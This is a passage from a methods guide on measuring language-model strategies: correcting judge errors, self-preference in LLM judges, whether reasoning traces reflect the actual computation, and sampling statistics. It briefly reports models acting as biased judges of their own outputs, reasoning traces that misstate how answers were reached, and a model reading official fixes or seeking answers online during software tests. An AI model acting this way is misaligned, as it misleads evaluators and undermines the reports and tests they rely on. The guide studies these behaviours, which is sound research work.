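The example assumes the researcher knows the error rates exactly. If the researcher estimates specificity at 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate falls to 0.8%, and at 0.96 it rises to 3.1%. Errors of this size are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The model got three of 94 pairs wrong, which gave an estimated specificity of 0.968. Whenever the model classified fewer than 3.2%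 of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative number, and the researchers set the estimate to zero. The formula also gives zero or less for the silent judge in *Catching One in Five*, despite the 23 confirmed defects.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the corrected estimate's uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose people hand-code 200 random responses to estimate those error rates, and the judge labels 1,000 others. For the 2% category, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Unlimited labels from the judge would reduce this only to about 1.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Estimating the rate by counting the declining responses among the 200 hand-coded ones would give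 a standard error of 1 point.

For a rare strategy, using a judge and correcting for its errors can give a worse estimate than hand-coding alone. For a strategy that a model uses half the time, the same judge reduces the standard error from 3.5 points with hand-coding alone to 2.9. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also find that a judge helps most near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

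### Several categories

With more than two categories, the researcher needs to know which ones the coder confuses. A *confusion matrix* records this. In the invented example below, each column shows how a judge labels responses that truly belong to one category.

| Judge's label | Truly direct | Truly stepwise | Truly declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Stepwise solution | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
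| Declining | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose the true shares are 20% direct, 70% stepwise and 10% declining. The judge will label 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 70% = 21.5% of responses as direct, and similar sums give 66% stepwise and 12.5% declining. If M is the matrix, the observed shares are M times the true shares, so

true shares = M⁻¹ × observed shares,

where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M. This amounts to solving three equations for the three true shares. If a response can have several labels, the researcher can apply the two-category formula to each label separately.

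Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated paper reviews with six grades, using a simulated judge that favoured the middle ones. The "weak accept" category contained 250 papers. The judge's labels gave an average count of 312, and the correction lowered this to 265 but raised the standard error from about 2 papers to about 12.

Larger schemes make this worse. A scheme with k exclusive categories has k(k − 1) separate error rates, which is 2 for two categories and 182 for fourteen. If one category makes up 2% of responses, 200 hand-coded examples will contain about four from which to estimate all of its error rates. Coding errors are therefore hard to correct for in long lists of strategies like those in the previous section, even when each label seems clear. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that some confusions never happen.

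### When errors differ between models

A judge that makes the same errors on every model can still rank the models correctly. Suppose model C declines 10% of the time and model D declines 5%. A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 on both will report 13.5% and 9.25%. Both figures are too high and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4.25, but C still has the higher rate.

Now suppose D hedges a lot, and the judge often mistakes the hedging for declining, so its specificity on D's responses is only 0.85. The measured rate is still 13.5% for C but is 18.75% for D, so D appears to decline more often than C when it actually declines half as often. Collecting more responses would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Correcting both models with the error rates measured on C widens the false gap, because C goes back to 10% while D comes out at 16.2%. The correction divides any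 mismatch in error rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is smaller for a weaker judge, so the same mismatch produces a larger error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting for judge errors made a comparison between two models less accurate. Judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but labels from one of the judges, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with sensitivity + specificity − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends that researchers report this number for each model they compare.

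### Judges and familiar text

Judges may favour their own outputs, which would produce this kind of uneven error. The evidence that they do is fairly strong, though not unanimous. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Because the answers were the same, their quality can't explain the gap.

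Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open models and found that judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. A simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and for the others, made Qwen look very biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

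Part of the cause may be that judges prefer text they find predictable. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family, and accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Length can also affect scores. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

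Precise criteria don't reliably stop a model judge from favoring its own responses. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. The judge gpt-oss-120b was about six times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. Its preference was much smaller and statistically uncertain on a test of following instructions. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

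In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two judge models that followed a rubric scored each other's answers and their own within about 0.01, and longer answers did not score higher. However, the study tested only one model from each family, so it can't rule out self-preference in general. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every judge.

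These studies are about quality, and a judge has no obvious reason to prefer calling its own work "curve fitting" rather than "simple arithmetic". Self-preference is more likely to affect labels that imply criticism, such as "guess" or "unsupported assumption". The time-series questionnaire contains several of these, and its judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the two models under study. Rechtorík and colleagues argue that the judge's 90.3% agreement with people makes a significant self-preference unlikely. But overall agreement can be high even if most of the errors favour one model. It would be better to compare the judge's labels with the human labels separately for each model, although there would be only 18 examples for each.

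### Many model labels and a few human ones

If errors differ between models, researchers need hand-coded responses from each one. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine a small number of these with many labels from a judge. A version called PPI++ estimates a strategy's share as

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose human coders mark 12% of a sample of responses as declining, while the judge marks 18% of that sample and 15% of the full set. The judge's lower rate on the full set is evidence that the sample happened to contain too many declining responses. With λ = 1, the estimate falls by the 3-point difference, from 12% to 9%. The method sets λ to minimise the uncertainty, so λ is near zero for a poor judge and the estimate stays close to the human figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction lacks this safeguard because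 it divides by a number that shrinks as the judge gets worse.

In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, this method gave a difference of less than one point, while the shared correction gave nearly nine.

PPI++ requires the hand-coded sample to have the same mix of strategies as the full set. Researchers who collect extra examples of a rare category, such as declining, break that condition unless they reweight the sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a different mix as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes another way of calibrating judges, tested both kinds of approach. When the share of positive cases in the hand-labelled data differed from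 that in the test data, its own method was off by up to 14 percentage points, while the average error of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 1 point.

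## Whether the written steps show the method actually used

Even a coder who never makes a mistake is only classifying text. Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 by writing that 6 + 9 is 15, so it puts down 5 and carries 1, and that 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, which gives 95. The coder files the response under column addition. That label could stand for three claims:

- The text describes column addition.
- The model computed by column addition, so the network worked out the ones digit, the carry and the tens digit.
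- Column addition caused the answer, so a different carry would have produced a different answer.

The text can describe column addition even if the model recalled 95 from memory and wrote steps to fit. The model can also do the column addition while recalling the sum, then output the recalled number regardless of what the addition gives. Reading a response shows only which method the text describes. Researchers have to measure activity inside the network to find out what the model computed, and they have to change a step and observe the effect to find out what caused the answer.

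A strategy profile depends only on which method the written steps describe, but predictions based on the profile also depend on whether the model used that method. The earlier estimate of how model B's accuracy would fall on longer numbers assumed that model B multiplies digit by digit when it writes that it does.

When a provider hides the reasoning trace, a coder can describe only the reply. If the provider shows a summary of the trace, the coder has more to read, but the summary may present two abandoned attempts and a lucky check as one tidy derivation, so a label that fits the summary may not fit the trace. In either case, outsiders can't test what caused the answer, because they can't edit hidden steps, and editing a summary does nothing if the model worked from the full trace. Measuring the computation requires access to the network, which most providers of commercial models don't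 give.

Researchers therefore tend to study models with open traces. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models for this reason. Most of the evidence below comes from models whose weights anyone can download and may not apply to the largest commercial models.

### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports the best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation. Researchers traced activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, and the other determined that the sum had to end in 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

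When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

The researchers also had evidence that the last-digit path affected the output. The same component was active when the model predicted a publication year ending in 5 in a journal citation. Replacing it with the component for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

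This was one small model, and its explanation came after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce it. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. But the same research also examined written reasoning, with mixed results. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the model computing the square root of 64, as its text described. On another problem, which required the cosine of a large number, its text reported a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it.

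Later work has found that models' reports about their own processing vary in accuracy. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* trained models to sort lists, play chess and do other tasks without written steps, then asked them to explain their moves, which they did poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) planted concepts in a model's internal activity and found that the model could sometimes report them accurately.

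Training can improve such reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences. After further training on accurate self-reports, the models reported preferences that correlated at about 0.75 with the ones they used, in areas that this further training hadn't covered. However, the models may have learned facts about their own preferences without observing how they reached any particular decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports lagged far behind good decisions during training and then appeared suddenly, so a model that has just learned a new strategy may be especially bad at describing it.

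### Changing a digit in the working

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) returned to addition, this time testing the written steps of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. For 111 + 435, the model typically writes 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers prepared 256 traces in this form, changed a digit in one step, and checked whether the next number changed to match. For example, if 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that relies on the written step should continue with 641.

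Averaged over the steps, the model's next number followed the change 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy a sum it had just written, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original one otherwise. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model determined its answer independently of the trace. That conclusion seems too strong, because the earlier lines of working were still correct and the model could have added 541 and 5 again.

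The researchers then let the model continue freely after the change and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the remaining 23.3% it got the right answer without mentioning the error. In one of these, the change had turned 252 + 100 into 252 + 500, and the model continued with "− 325", which gives the correct 427. No one would add 252 and 175 that way without already having the answer, or at least a strong constraint on it.

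The corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have made them because it rechecked the step, or because the step didn't lead to an answer it already had.

The test may also change how the model works. When Kang and colleagues altered activity in the network's middle layers instead of the text, the next number usually changed to match. Altering earlier or later layers mostly left the original number unchanged. They think that the early layers detect a faulty step and that the model then stops relying on it. To test this, they forced the model to draw on earlier text in the pattern it uses when nothing is wrong, and the altered digits had more influence, as they had predicted. So the 39.3% may understate how much the model relies on its written steps when nobody alters them.

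### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues studied when a model's answer becomes fixed. They gave nine open-weight models seven sets of reasoning problems and split each reasoning trace into steps. At the end of each step, they used a technique called the *logit lens* to convert the network's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet.

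The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, including steps where the model was uncommitted and the text hadn't given the answer. The researchers' detectors flagged about 168,000 mismatches. In 58.0% of these, the written reasoning continued while the internal measure barely changed. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret these steps as reasoning written after the model had settled on its answer.

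Two experiments support them. Cutting the trace at one of these steps and making the model answer gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps lowered it more.

The 58.0% figure is less certain than the experimental results. The category covers mismatched steps where the internal measure hardly changes, which could include steps where the text has given the answer but the measure has stayed low. Another detector flagged cases where the measure settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. 85% of the supposed late reasoning lacked this pattern, which would be surprising if the model had usually settled on an answer early. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses commitment to a wrong one.

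For strategy coding, the result mainly weakens the claim that the written steps caused the answer. A model might reach 95 before writing anything and then accurately describe how it got there. But if the steps made no difference to the answer, the response is closer to a direct answer than its label suggests, and the profile overstates how much the model relies on written steps.

Reading the text more carefully wouldn't necessarily fix this. Three language-model judges given only the traces agreed well with each other (AC1 of 0.78), but they labelled 82% of the cases they inspected as early commitment, where the internal measure indicated reasoning after commitment.

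### Tasks that the model can't do without writing

A reasonable objection is that these experiments often use problems the model could solve without writing out steps. On harder tasks, it probably has to write its intermediate results in the trace. For example, a model that can't multiply two ten-digit numbers unaided must write down partial products, and a coder can check whether they match the column method.

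In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found support for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways: by applying a classifier to the model's internal activity, by cutting off the trace and forcing an answer, and by asking another language model to identify any conclusion in the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the answer was apparent from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much closer to chance and improved gradually.

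Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the internal and text-based predictions improved as the trace went on, where zero means they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so much of the mismatch remained even on hard problems. Stopping each model once the classifier was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the factual questions and 30% on the science questions, while keeping accuracy similar.

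Li, Yang and colleagues, however, found that across 35 combinations of model and problem set, their timing measure agreed less with the written reasoning where that reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation came from ProsQA, a planning task where agreement ranged from 4.4% to 36.5% even though written reasoning helped a lot. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement ranged from 69.5% to 81.2% across models, which fits Boppana and colleagues' results. The reply looks right for hard science questions, but the ProsQA results suggest that a trace can be useful without showing when the model reached its answer.

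### Checking moves in the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) tested the part of the trace where the model checks its own work. The task was based on the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31.

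The models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, solved about 95% of the problems. The researchers found six dominant patterns in the models' traces, including drawing an analogy, systematic search, and human-like strategic problem solving. In episodes of strategic problem solving, they then corrected mistaken checks and corrupted sound ones. Both changes affected whether the final solution was right, so at least this part of the text influenced the answer.

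The study also connected the text to activity inside the network. These models contain many specialised subnetworks, called *experts*, and send each token through only a few of them. A small set of experts strongly affected checking, and the researchers could make a model check its work by adding those experts' combined output. This is stronger evidence than text alone that "checking" describes something the model does. The experiments didn't test whether the same is true of the six patterns, so a trace that reads like systematic search could still come from some other computation.

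### Inferring a strategy from answers

Another approach is to ignore the written steps and test which strategy best predicts the model's answers. This works even when the provider hides the reasoning trace, but only if the candidate strategies sometimes predict different answers.

A model asked to pick the larger of two decimals might compare them place by place or treat the digits after the point as a whole number. For 0.82 and 0.35, both strategies give 0.82. For 0.8 and 0.35, comparing by place gives 0.8, but the whole-number strategy gives 0.35 because 35 is more than 8.

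Even a model that follows one strategy will sometimes slip. If it slips with a constant probability e, and m of its n answers match the strategy's predictions, the likelihood of its answers is

L = (1 − e)ᵐ eⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The value of e that makes L largest is the share of answers that don't match. Suppose the model answers ten problems, five on which the strategies agree and five on which they differ. It gives the expected answer to all of the first five. On the other five, its answers match place value four times and the whole-number strategy once. That makes nine matches for place value and six for the whole-number strategy.

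| Strategy | Matches | Slip rate e | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place value | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 |
| Whole number | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 0.0012 |
| Guessing | n/a | 0.5 (fixed) | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0010 |

The answers are about 32 times as likely under place value as under the whole-number strategy, which fits them barely better than guessing does. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, recommends always including guessing among the candidate strategies. When there are few observations, he suggests classifying a person as following a strategy only if the slip rate is below about 0.30.

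Glöckner introduces the method with an example in which the ratio is much smaller. One strategy matches eight of ten choices and the other six, and he gives likelihoods of 0.30 and 0.25. These figures include the number of ways to arrange eight or six matches among ten choices. Without those factors, the ratio is 5.6 instead of 1.2. The factors don't belong in this comparison, because both likelihoods should be for the same ten answers in the same order. In his full method, which groups problems by type, they cancel out.

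Assuming a constant slip rate is a bigger worry for language models because their errors depend heavily on the problem, as the multiplication results showed. A method that fails on long numbers can be mistaken for a different method.

### Choosing problems that separate the candidates

If all ten decimal problems had been like 0.82 and 0.35, the two strategies would have had equal likelihoods however many answers the researcher collected. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) describes a real case involving the priority heuristic, a theory of how people choose between gambles. The researchers who introduced it tested it against an established theory, but the two theories made the same prediction on 89% of the problems. When other researchers used more problems on which the predictions differed, the priority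 heuristic did much worse.

Jekel and colleagues propose a procedure for avoiding this. The researcher writes down what each strategy predicts for every possible problem, measures how far apart the predictions are, and keeps the problems with the largest average distance. The researcher then makes sure that the selected problems separate every pair of strategies. In simulations with known strategies, these problems led to more correct classifications than randomly chosen ones.

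Wrong answers can distinguish strategies that lead to the same right answer. Someone who adds by columns and forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59. A model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, might also get 85, but it could just as well get 105. In 31 + 42 there is nothing to carry, so only the second method's error is possible, and a poor estimate could still give 63 or 83. To tell these methods apart, a researcher would therefore include sums without carries and look at which wrong answers appear.

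Problems chosen this way are unusual and may change which strategy a model uses. They are good for identifying the strategy behind a set of answers but give a poor estimate of how often the model uses that strategy on ordinary problems.

### Response length as extra evidence

Some strategies give the same answers but take different amounts of work. In Patil and colleagues' test, a model should get the right total for a short sum whether it multiplies or adds term by term, but if it adds, it should write more as the number of terms grows.

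Glöckner's method combines such evidence with the answers. He used people's decision times and confidence ratings, and the length of a response could take the place of time for a language model. The method assumes that the logarithm of the time on problem i is normally distributed around

μ + tᵢR,

where tᵢ is how long the strategy should take on that problem relative to the others, and μ and R are an average and a scale that the researcher fits to the data. If a strategy predicts no differences, R drops out. The researcher multiplies the likelihood of the answers by the likelihood of the times, then penalises strategies that need more fitted numbers.

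Length can be strong evidence. Suppose response lengths have the same spread under both strategies, and one response is one standard deviation from the length that strategy A predicts and three from the length that strategy B predicts. That single response is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely under A as under B, while the ten decimal answers together gave a ratio of only 32.

Glöckner tested the method on simulated people who chose between two products using recommendations from four advisers. With a slip rate of 25%, answers alone identified 79% of those who simply counted recommendations and 61% of those who guessed. Adding times and confidence raised these figures to 94% and 83%. When the differences in time and confidence were small, however, the method often mistook a strategy that predicts such differences for one that predicts none. With language models there is a further risk that length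 reflects a wordy style, or a long explanation added after the answer. (Token counts can give clues about hidden traces too, as a later section explains.)

### Slips or a mixture of strategies

The examples so far assumed that each model uses one strategy, but many models switch between several. Suppose one model always compares decimals by place value but slips 20% of the time. Another never slips, but uses place value in 80% of runs and the whole-number strategy in the other 20%. On 0.8 and 0.35, both models pick 0.8 in 80% of runs. On 0.82 and 0.35, the model that slips is still right 80% of the time, while the model that switches is always right because both of its strategies pick 0.82. Problems on which the strategies agree can therefore help distinguish slips from switching.

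*A shift in strategy or "error"?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) compares two kinds of explanation for a person's repeated choices, a single strategy with slips and a mixture of strategies. The comparison penalizes explanations flexible enough to fit almost any data. In an existing dataset, a single strategy with slips best described some people and a mixture best described others.

Economists study repeated games with a related technique, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's *strategy frequency estimation method*. A common example of such a game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The table shows the choices three strategies would produce over five rounds against a partner who defects once.

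| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger (defect for good after a defection) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

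Suppose a player's moves match the tit-for-tat row exactly. If the slip rate is 5%, the likelihood of those moves is 0.95⁵ under tit-for-tat and 0.95⁴ × 0.05 under each of the other two strategies, which differ from them in one move. Tit-for-tat is therefore 19 times as likely to produce them as either alternative. If the current estimate is that 40% of players always cooperate, 30% use tit-for-tat and 30% use the third strategy, the chance that this player uses tit-for-tat is 0.3 × 19 / (0.3 × 19 + 0.4 + 0.3), or 89%.

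The method looks for the shares and slip rate that make everyone's moves most likely. If πₖ is the share of strategy k and Pᵢ(k) is the likelihood of player i's moves under it, the method maximises

Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖPᵢ(k)).

One way to do this is to calculate each player's chances as above, average them to get new shares, and repeat until the shares stop changing. Each player follows one strategy throughout, so the shares describe a population of players. For a language model, separate runs can replace players, but a run that switches strategy halfway will look like one with many slips.

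*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the method to estimate the shares of six strategies among 234 people who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. When participants could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those playing a person used tit-for-tat and 15% always cooperated. Among those playing GPT-5.2, an estimated 0% used tit-for-tat and 40% always cooperated. Without chat, an estimated 40% of those playing GPT-5.2 always defected.

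The estimates for GPT-5.2 show how much such results depend on the situation. Tit-for-tat was its most common strategy under every condition, but the share varied from 47.3% to 90.3%. When players could chat only before the first round, 42.9% of its play fitted grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the variation to the moves the AI faced, not to a change in the AI. If a partner never defects, the AI has no chance to show how it would respond to defection.

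### Missing strategies and identical predictions

None of these methods can find a strategy that isn't on the list of candidates. The shares have to add up to 100%, so responses that used a missing strategy get counted under the listed strategies that most resemble it. A high slip rate is a warning sign, but a missing strategy that usually gives the same answers as a listed one won't cause a high rate. Before researchers traced addition inside Claude, few would have listed "estimate the sum roughly and compute the last digit exactly" as a candidate.

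In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) estimated opponents' strategies in a simplified poker game and a negotiation game from a library of known strategies. When a mixture of strategies from the library could reproduce the opponent's play, their method learned to respond almost perfectly, with far less data than methods that don't use a library. When the library was too incomplete for any mixture to do this, methods based on it did no better than assuming that the opponent chose at random.

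A complete list of strategies doesn't help distinguish two that predict the same observations, which Nguyen and colleagues call *observationally equivalent*. If their combined share is 40%, a 40–0 split fits the data exactly as well as a 20–20 split, so the data can't determine each strategy's share. Glöckner describes a one-sided version of this problem in research on human decisions. A strategy that weighs all the evidence can produce the same choices as simpler ones if the weights are right, so the reported shares of the simple strategies are upper limits.

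Nguyen and colleagues want to play well against an opponent, and the same response is best against all equivalent strategies, so they don't need to tell those strategies apart. A researcher who wants to predict performance on new problems does need to, because multiplying and adding term by term, for example, give the same totals for short sums but may not for long ones.

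## Estimating strategy frequencies from repeated samples

Suppose a researcher runs a model 20 times on each of 50 problems and finds that 30% of the 1,000 responses call a tool. That figure applies only to one model version with one system prompt, set of tools, reasoning effort, token limit and temperature, on one mix of problems. Changing any of these can change the figure, sometimes by more than the difference between two models. Even with all of these fixed, 1,000 responses sampled 20 per problem can provide only about as much information as 95 independent ones.

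### Conditions that change the profile

The wording of a question can affect how often a model calls a tool, even when the question doesn't mention tools. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gave six open models problems about molecules, graphs and other subjects, along with programs that could help, and put each problem in five wordings. On the graph problems, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. Most of the difference came from a clause asking for only the answer. Without that clause, the gap between the highest and lowest call rates fell from 69 percentage points to 9. But the wordings that reduced tool use in one model often didn't in another, so researchers can't solve the problem by avoiding one wording.

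How a model calls its tools also affects how often it uses them. When three models could request the molecule programs only in plain text, they did so in 84% to 90% of runs on average, and each model's rate varied by 22 to 43 percentage points between wordings. When the same programs were available in each model's own tool-calling format, all three models called one in every run.

Higher reasoning effort can change the method as well as the length of a response. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software repair tasks where the project's history could contain the official fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, it still tried to look up an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high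 effort. The effect of effort also depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that more effort led to more turns on one set of software tasks, but on another benchmark the model wrote more in about the same number of turns.

A token limit can distort a profile by cutting off the longest responses. If researchers discard unfinished responses, stepwise solutions will look rarer than they are. If researchers code unfinished responses as declining, declining will look more common than it is. They can easily check for distortion by raising the limit. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski quadrupled it for two models, the proportion of runs cut short fell from 12% to 1% for one and from 22% to 2% for the other, but the effect of wording on tool use stayed about the same.

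*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it calls a tool, and at temperature 1 the probability of a call is spread evenly across problems from one third to one. The average call rate is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always calls a tool on problems where that probability was above one half and never on the rest, so the call rate rises to 75%.

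A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared runs of one pinned model version in June and August. At the low-effort setting, the model used its thinking mode in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs. Switching to a new version can affect results more than rewording the prompt. When *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used models as peer reviewers, changes to the prompt or the surrounding software moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between old and new versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

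Finally, a strategy's overall share depends on the mix of problems, as the earlier finance and cryptography results suggest. If a model calls a calculator on 80% of long multiplications and 10% of short ones, it calls the calculator on 45% of problems when the mix is even, but on 24% when four fifths of the problems are short.

To compare models, researchers should therefore use the same problems, tools and wordings, preferably several wordings, and set a token limit that few responses reach. Each provider defines its own effort levels, so researchers can't fully match effort across models, and it is better to report a profile for each level. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) asked models for one answer to puzzles with several correct answers. They set a good example of what to record by listing the exact model identifiers,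 effort settings, prompts, token limit and month of collection, and noting that they left the temperature at the provider's default.

### Why 1,000 responses can count as 95

If the 1,000 responses were independent, the standard error of the 30% share would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1000), or 1.4 percentage points. But responses to the same problem tend to be alike. In the extreme case, the model calls a tool in all 20 runs on each of 15 problems and in no run on the other 35. The share is still 30%, but the last 19 runs on each problem add no information, so the researcher effectively has 50 observations.

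The *within-problem correlation*, r, measures how alike these responses are. It is 1 in the extreme case and 0 if the chance of a tool call is the same on every problem. In between, it is the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between problems. With m responses to each problem, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated share by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)r,

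which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to survey research in the 1960s. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Dividing 1,000 by 10.5 gives an *effective sample size* of about 95, and the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 95), or 4.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%, where the independent formula would have given 27% to 33%.

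The same 1,000 responses tell the researcher more if they cover more problems:

| Problems | Runs per problem | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

However often the model runs a problem, that problem can never count for more than 1/r independent observations, which is two when r = 0.5. (Repeated runs have diminishing returns in mathematics too, for a different reason that the next section covers.)

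Real correlations are often this high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 in whether AI agents answered questions correctly. They rightly recommend adding questions before adding runs, but one of their standard error formulas divides by the total number of runs, which ignores the clustering. Neither study measured strategies, and r can differ between strategies, so researchers should estimate it from their own data.

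The design effect applies when the 50 problems represent a larger set of similar ones. If the researcher cares only about those 50, perhaps to see whether an update changed the model's behaviour on a fixed test, the only source of error is the randomness of the runs. The standard error in the example then falls to about 1 point.

### Resampling whole problems

Researchers can get an interval without calculating r. They draw 50 problems at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all 20 responses to each problem drawn and calculate the share. After repeating this several thousand times, they use the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. This is a *bootstrap* by problem, and software such as *evalci* (2026) can run it. If several problems come from one template, researchers should resample templates instead.

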